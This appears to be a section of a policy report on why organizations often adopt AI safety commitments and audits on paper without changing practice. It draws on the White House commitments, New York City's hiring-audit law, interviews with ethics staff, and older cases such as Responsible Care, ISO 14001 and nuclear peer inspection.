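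Security for model weights had the lowest average, 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper's results section gives 23%, because its table credits Palantir with all three security criteria.) A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security measures. Some of the signatories build few models of their own. Still, at least one company had published something on each of the three criteria, so it is possible to disclose a little without helping anyone steal the weights.

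The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, had the six highest scores. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. A better explanation than size is that the forum admits only companies that build the most capable models, and those companies have the most to disclose and the most people asking them to. Apple is far larger than OpenAI or Anthropic but came last, and IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce, also large, scored 50% to 53%.

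Membership also raises the score directly, since some companies got credit for sharing information on risks largely because they belonged to the forum. But that criterion is worth only about 3 percentage points, and the gap is 34. Inflection, the only company that signed in July 2023 and never joined the forum, scored 37%. Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024, however, so its score is weak evidence that membership helps. Amazon and Meta joined ten months after the four founders and scored slightly lower than all of them. This would fit equally well if the forum improves its members a little each year or if the most careful companies founded it. Scores from before and after each company joined could help decide between these explanations, but Wang and colleagues scored each company only once.

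For the same reason, the study can't show whether the commitments changed anything. A company that scored 67% might have scored the same without signing. The result most relevant to shallow compliance is that companies that made nearly identical promises scored further apart than the frameworks in the SaferAI study did.

### New York City's hiring audits

A law should change what organizations do more than a promise does, because someone can enforce it. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools every year for differences in outcomes by race and sex. Employers must also post the audit results and tell applicants about the tool.

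For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for the audits and notices as a job seeker would. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, the share with an audit was also about 5%, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*.

The other 95% have not necessarily broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than anything else, or lets it overrule human judgment. Two employers could use the same software but only one might need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Some employers may not use such tools at all. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reported that the law had led some to avoid them. Others may have commissioned an audit and decided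 not to publish it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't.

Honest employers may also take on legal risk by publishing their audit results. Federal regulators treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's as a warning sign. The city's law doesn't require employers to meet that standard, but an employer that posts a bad result gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it. Auditing and publishing honestly can therefore cost much more than the auditor's fee, which makes it more tempting to comply only on paper or publish nothing.

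The published audits also have weaknesses. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours finding 116 of them, in 44 reports. Most used real applicants' data, but 16% of the reports used test data, some of it from a random number generator. For tools that score people, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Random scores put about half of every group above the median, so the tool will look fair however it treats real applicants.

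Missing data can also hide large differences in selection rates. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's rate is 80% of the men's, exactly at the threshold. Suppose another 50 applicants didn't give their sex, and all of them were women. If the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 40 out of 150, or 53% of the men's. If it selected them all, the women's rate would be 120% of the men's. These are extreme cases, but 83% of the audits were missing race or sex for some applicants, and in several, the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest.

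Even so, 53% of the audits reported at least one ratio below 80%. This is compatible with Wright and colleagues' finding that 96% of individual ratios were above that line, because a single audit can contain many ratios, and one of theirs contained about 30. So some employers did publish unflattering results. But an auditor that declared whether tools "passed" various standards had no published audit in which anything failed.

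The law's fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or up to $547,500 a year. If an audit cost $50,000, an invented figure, an employer would save money on average by ignoring the law whenever the chance of paying the full $547,500 was below about 9%. The real chance appears to be lower. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller audited the city agency that enforces the law and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had found one possible violation among 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide.

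On those figures, the agency noticed about 6% of the possible violations at companies it had already decided to look at. If it looked at one employer in ten, its overall chance of noticing a violation would be about 0.6%, and the fine would have to reach roughly $8.5 million to make the audit worth its cost. The agency struggled most with employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), so the employers that ignored the law most completely were the least likely to be caught.

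Enforcement may be getting stricter. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, though their firm sells these audits and gains if employers expect stricter enforcement. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes an agency with a more aggressive commissioner, more money and more staff. If the cost model is right, many more audits should appear in the next year or two. If employers instead rewrite their descriptions of how they use the software, the law's definition will have had more effect on them than its fines.

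New York City has also had trouble with its own AI rules. McDonough (2026), in *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*, reports that the city had only partly carried out 2023 recommendations on how its government should use AI.

### What staff inside companies report

The best account of decoupling inside AI companies comes from interviews that Ahlawat and colleagues conducted in 2023 with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight US technology companies. Most could describe in detail how they found and measured problems, but many didn't know what product teams had done about them. One team got a fairness measure built into the system its company used to test product changes, which made the measure routine but didn't oblige anyone to act on it. One interviewee, brought in three months before a major launch, was told that "it doesn't matter what you find", even though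 the company had clear AI guidelines and release procedures.

Measuring problems spread further inside these companies than fixing them, because measuring a problem rarely gets in a product team's way, while fixing it can delay a launch. Staff got the most done when they could present a fix as a way to comply with a regulation or improve the product. Harms whose fixes couldn't be presented either way rarely got attention.

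*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who do responsible AI work, published from 2019 to August 2025. Early studies found individual enthusiasts improvising. From 2023 on, more companies had specialist jobs, standard documents, internal audits and software for fairness tests, and some considered good documentation when judging employees' performance. Yet more than 120 of the studies also reported that companies gave this work low priority compared with building and releasing AI. Staff described having too little time and money, and some feared that their procedures were becoming box-ticking. Startups struggled more than large companies.

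Some of the change is real. For example, some teams now test for bias while they are still deciding what to build, which their predecessors didn't do. But almost all of this research relies on what staff told researchers, which doesn't show whether the products became safer. Interviews were the main method in 106 studies, and only two ran controlled experiments. Staff who feel ignored may understate how much is done, and people who agree to an interview about ethics probably care about it more than their colleagues do.

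### Older tests: hospitals, chemicals and certificates

Outside AI, researchers have been able to check what happened after adoption. *Customization or Conformity?* (Westphal, Gulati and Shortell, 1997) studied more than 2,700 American hospitals during the spread of total quality management, a set of methods for finding and fixing faults in everyday work. Early adopters tailored it to their own problems and became more efficient. Later adopters tended to take the standard version, which improved their standing more than their efficiency. Contact with other hospitals helped early adopters tailor the program but pushed later ones toward the standard form.

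Hospitals in the same network adopted the quality program at first because it was useful, and later because it was respectable. Gilardi and colleagues found the reverse for hospital payment reform, where evidence mattered more to later adopters. This is probably because anyone could look up a country's health spending, while a hospital manager couldn't easily see whether a quality program had worked elsewhere. Most AI safety practices are like the quality program in this way. The evidence on quality programs isn't experimental, though, and hospitals that adopt early and adapt carefully may simply be better run.

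After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American chemical industry association created the Responsible Care program and required its members to join. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution and emergency planning, and reported on their own progress. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members' toxic emissions with those of other chemical companies. Members did not improve faster, and some evidence suggested they improved more slowly. Companies with dirtier plants were also more likely to take part.

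That last finding complicates the comparison because companies with the most problems to hide behind a good reputation were more likely to join Responsible Care, which could make the program look worse than it was. City networks have the opposite bias because they attract the more careful agencies. King and Lenox compared rates of improvement, which removes some of this problem but not all.

A certificate from an outside auditor should be harder to fake. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes standards for how organizations manage quality, the environment and, since December 2023, AI. To get a certificate, an organization hires an accredited firm to check its procedures. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, studied more than 3,000 American industrial sites and found that those certified to the environmental standard, ISO 14001, cut their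 air pollution more than others, after allowing for their earlier records. Regular outside audits may explain why this program did better than Responsible Care, even though the companies chose and paid the auditors.

The AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, requires an organization to assign responsibilities, assess risks, keep records and review its own performance. It does not set an acceptable error rate. A vendor with the certificate has shown an auditor that it has a process for finding mistakes, but a hospital still has to test whether the vendor's tool records allergies that patients don't have. No study like Potoski and Prakash's seems to exist for this standard yet. Pollution was easier to study because American factories already had to report it to the government.

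### Plants that inspect each other

American nuclear power is the usual example of self-regulation that worked. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its teams, which include experienced staff from other companies, visit every plant and spend days watching how people work. Each plant gets a grade, and the chief executives learn at a private meeting how their plants compare. Joseph Rees's book on the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the industry's position after Three Mile Island, when another accident at any plant could have shut down the whole industry.

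The institute's grades are confidential, but the industry's insurer takes them into account. The federal regulator can also close a plant, as it did in 1987 when it shut down Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after operators were found sleeping on duty. The institute, which had criticized the plant for years, took its case to the owner's board of directors, and the company's top executives soon left.

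American plants became safer on most measures after 1979, but the regulator also tightened its rules, and every plant belonged to the institute, so there was no comparison group. Rees describes in detail how the pressure worked but does not measure its effect.

Most nuclear companies also sold power in their own regions and didn't compete for the same customers, so an executive lost little by letting another company's engineers into the control room. Anthropic and OpenAI would find that much harder because they do compete. Public agencies are more like the nuclear companies. San José, for example, doesn't lose business if San Diego's staff find out that its plan for AI incidents doesn't work.

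### Can an empty promise bind later?

Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert (2012) argue that shallow adoption sometimes leads to real adoption. In *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?*, they studied the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard for judging the social and environmental risks of large projects that banks finance. A bank might sign mainly for its reputation, but activists can then quote its promises back to it, and the staff it hires to write the reports may come to take the standard seriously. As a result, the bank gradually starts to follow the standard.

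In the cost model, a promise can raise the later penalty for breaking it. At a 10% chance of getting caught, shallow compliance costs 60, less than the real practice. If the promise becomes a legal duty and the penalty doubles from 500 to 1,000, shallow compliance costs 110, more than the real practice.

Something similar has happened in AI, where California now legally requires safety frameworks that companies once adopted voluntarily. Ahlawat and colleagues describe a smaller case, in which ethics staff had to persuade product teams to use an optional review before each release. Managers later made the review mandatory. Company policies also became firmer in the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, though new regulation arrived in the same years and could explain much of the change.

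Other evidence goes against the argument that companies grow into their promises. SaferAI's researchers found that some frameworks became weaker when companies revised them. The threat of fines also encourages vague wording. The companies that signed the White House commitments in September 2023 averaged 45% when Wang and colleagues scored them 15 months later. Responsible Care had been running for years when King and Lenox studied it.

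Outsiders can also be slow to penalize companies that exaggerate. Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dissipation of Debt Financing Privilege on Corporate AI Washing*, studied Chinese companies that wrote more about AI in their annual reports than their patents seemed to justify. The claims were about the companies' AI abilities, not safety. After the government made AI a national priority in 2021, the cost of borrowing rose by 0.125 percentage points more for these companies than for others, or $125,000 a year on a $100 million debt. But they had borrowed more cheaply than other companies for years, and the increase mainly removed that advantage.

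The cases suggest organizations tend to start keeping empty promises when someone who can cause them trouble, such as an activist, a manager or a state attorney general, keeps checking. One test would be to score the same 16 companies again. If promises change behavior by themselves, the late signers should have closed some of the gap with the early ones. If promises need someone to check them, progress should be greatest on subjects that laws have since covered.

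### When networks spread paperwork

| Program | Who checks | What failure can cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Nobody | Bad publicity | Average score of 53% |
| Responsible Care, 1990s | The companies themselves | Very little | No faster improvement than non-members |
| New York City's hiring audits | An auditor the employer hires, and a city agency that relies on complaints | Fines, rarely if ever imposed | About 5% of employers posted an audit |
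| ISO 14001 | An auditor the company hires | The certificate | Larger cuts in pollution |
| Nuclear peer inspection | Staff from other plants, backed by a regulator | Higher insurance costs, executives' jobs | Safer plants, with no comparison group |

The five programs differ in many ways besides their checks, so the order of the rows is suggestive at best. Together with the studies of staff and hospitals, they point to some conditions under which a network is likely to spread the document and not the practice:

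- members get credit for joining or publishing, whatever happens next
- each member decides for itself whether a rule applies to it
- most newcomers join because staying out has begun to look odd
- nobody outside sees the results, or those who see them can't make anyone act

AI networks meet several of these conditions. The Frontier Model Forum doesn't police its members, and the GovAI Coalition counts the agencies that have joined but not those that follow its templates. State education departments have copied guidance word for word without anyone checking what districts do with it.

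Free templates can make shallow compliance more attractive. If a template cuts the cost of the paper version from 10 to 1, the minimum chance of getting caught at which the real practice is worthwhile rises from 18% to 19.8%. If the network also shares trained testers, cutting the cost of the real practice from 100 to 60, that minimum falls to 11.8%. Sharing testers therefore does more to encourage real adoption than sharing templates.

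Public agencies could borrow the nuclear plants' method with little staff time. If 30 cities each sent two people to another city for three days a year to watch how it handles its AI tools, the visits would take 180 working days, less than one full-time employee works in a year. The visitors could ask to see the last tool the city turned down, or watch staff run through the incident plan. Small towns with nobody to spare could receive visits without making them, and larger cities would learn which parts of their templates a town clerk can't use.
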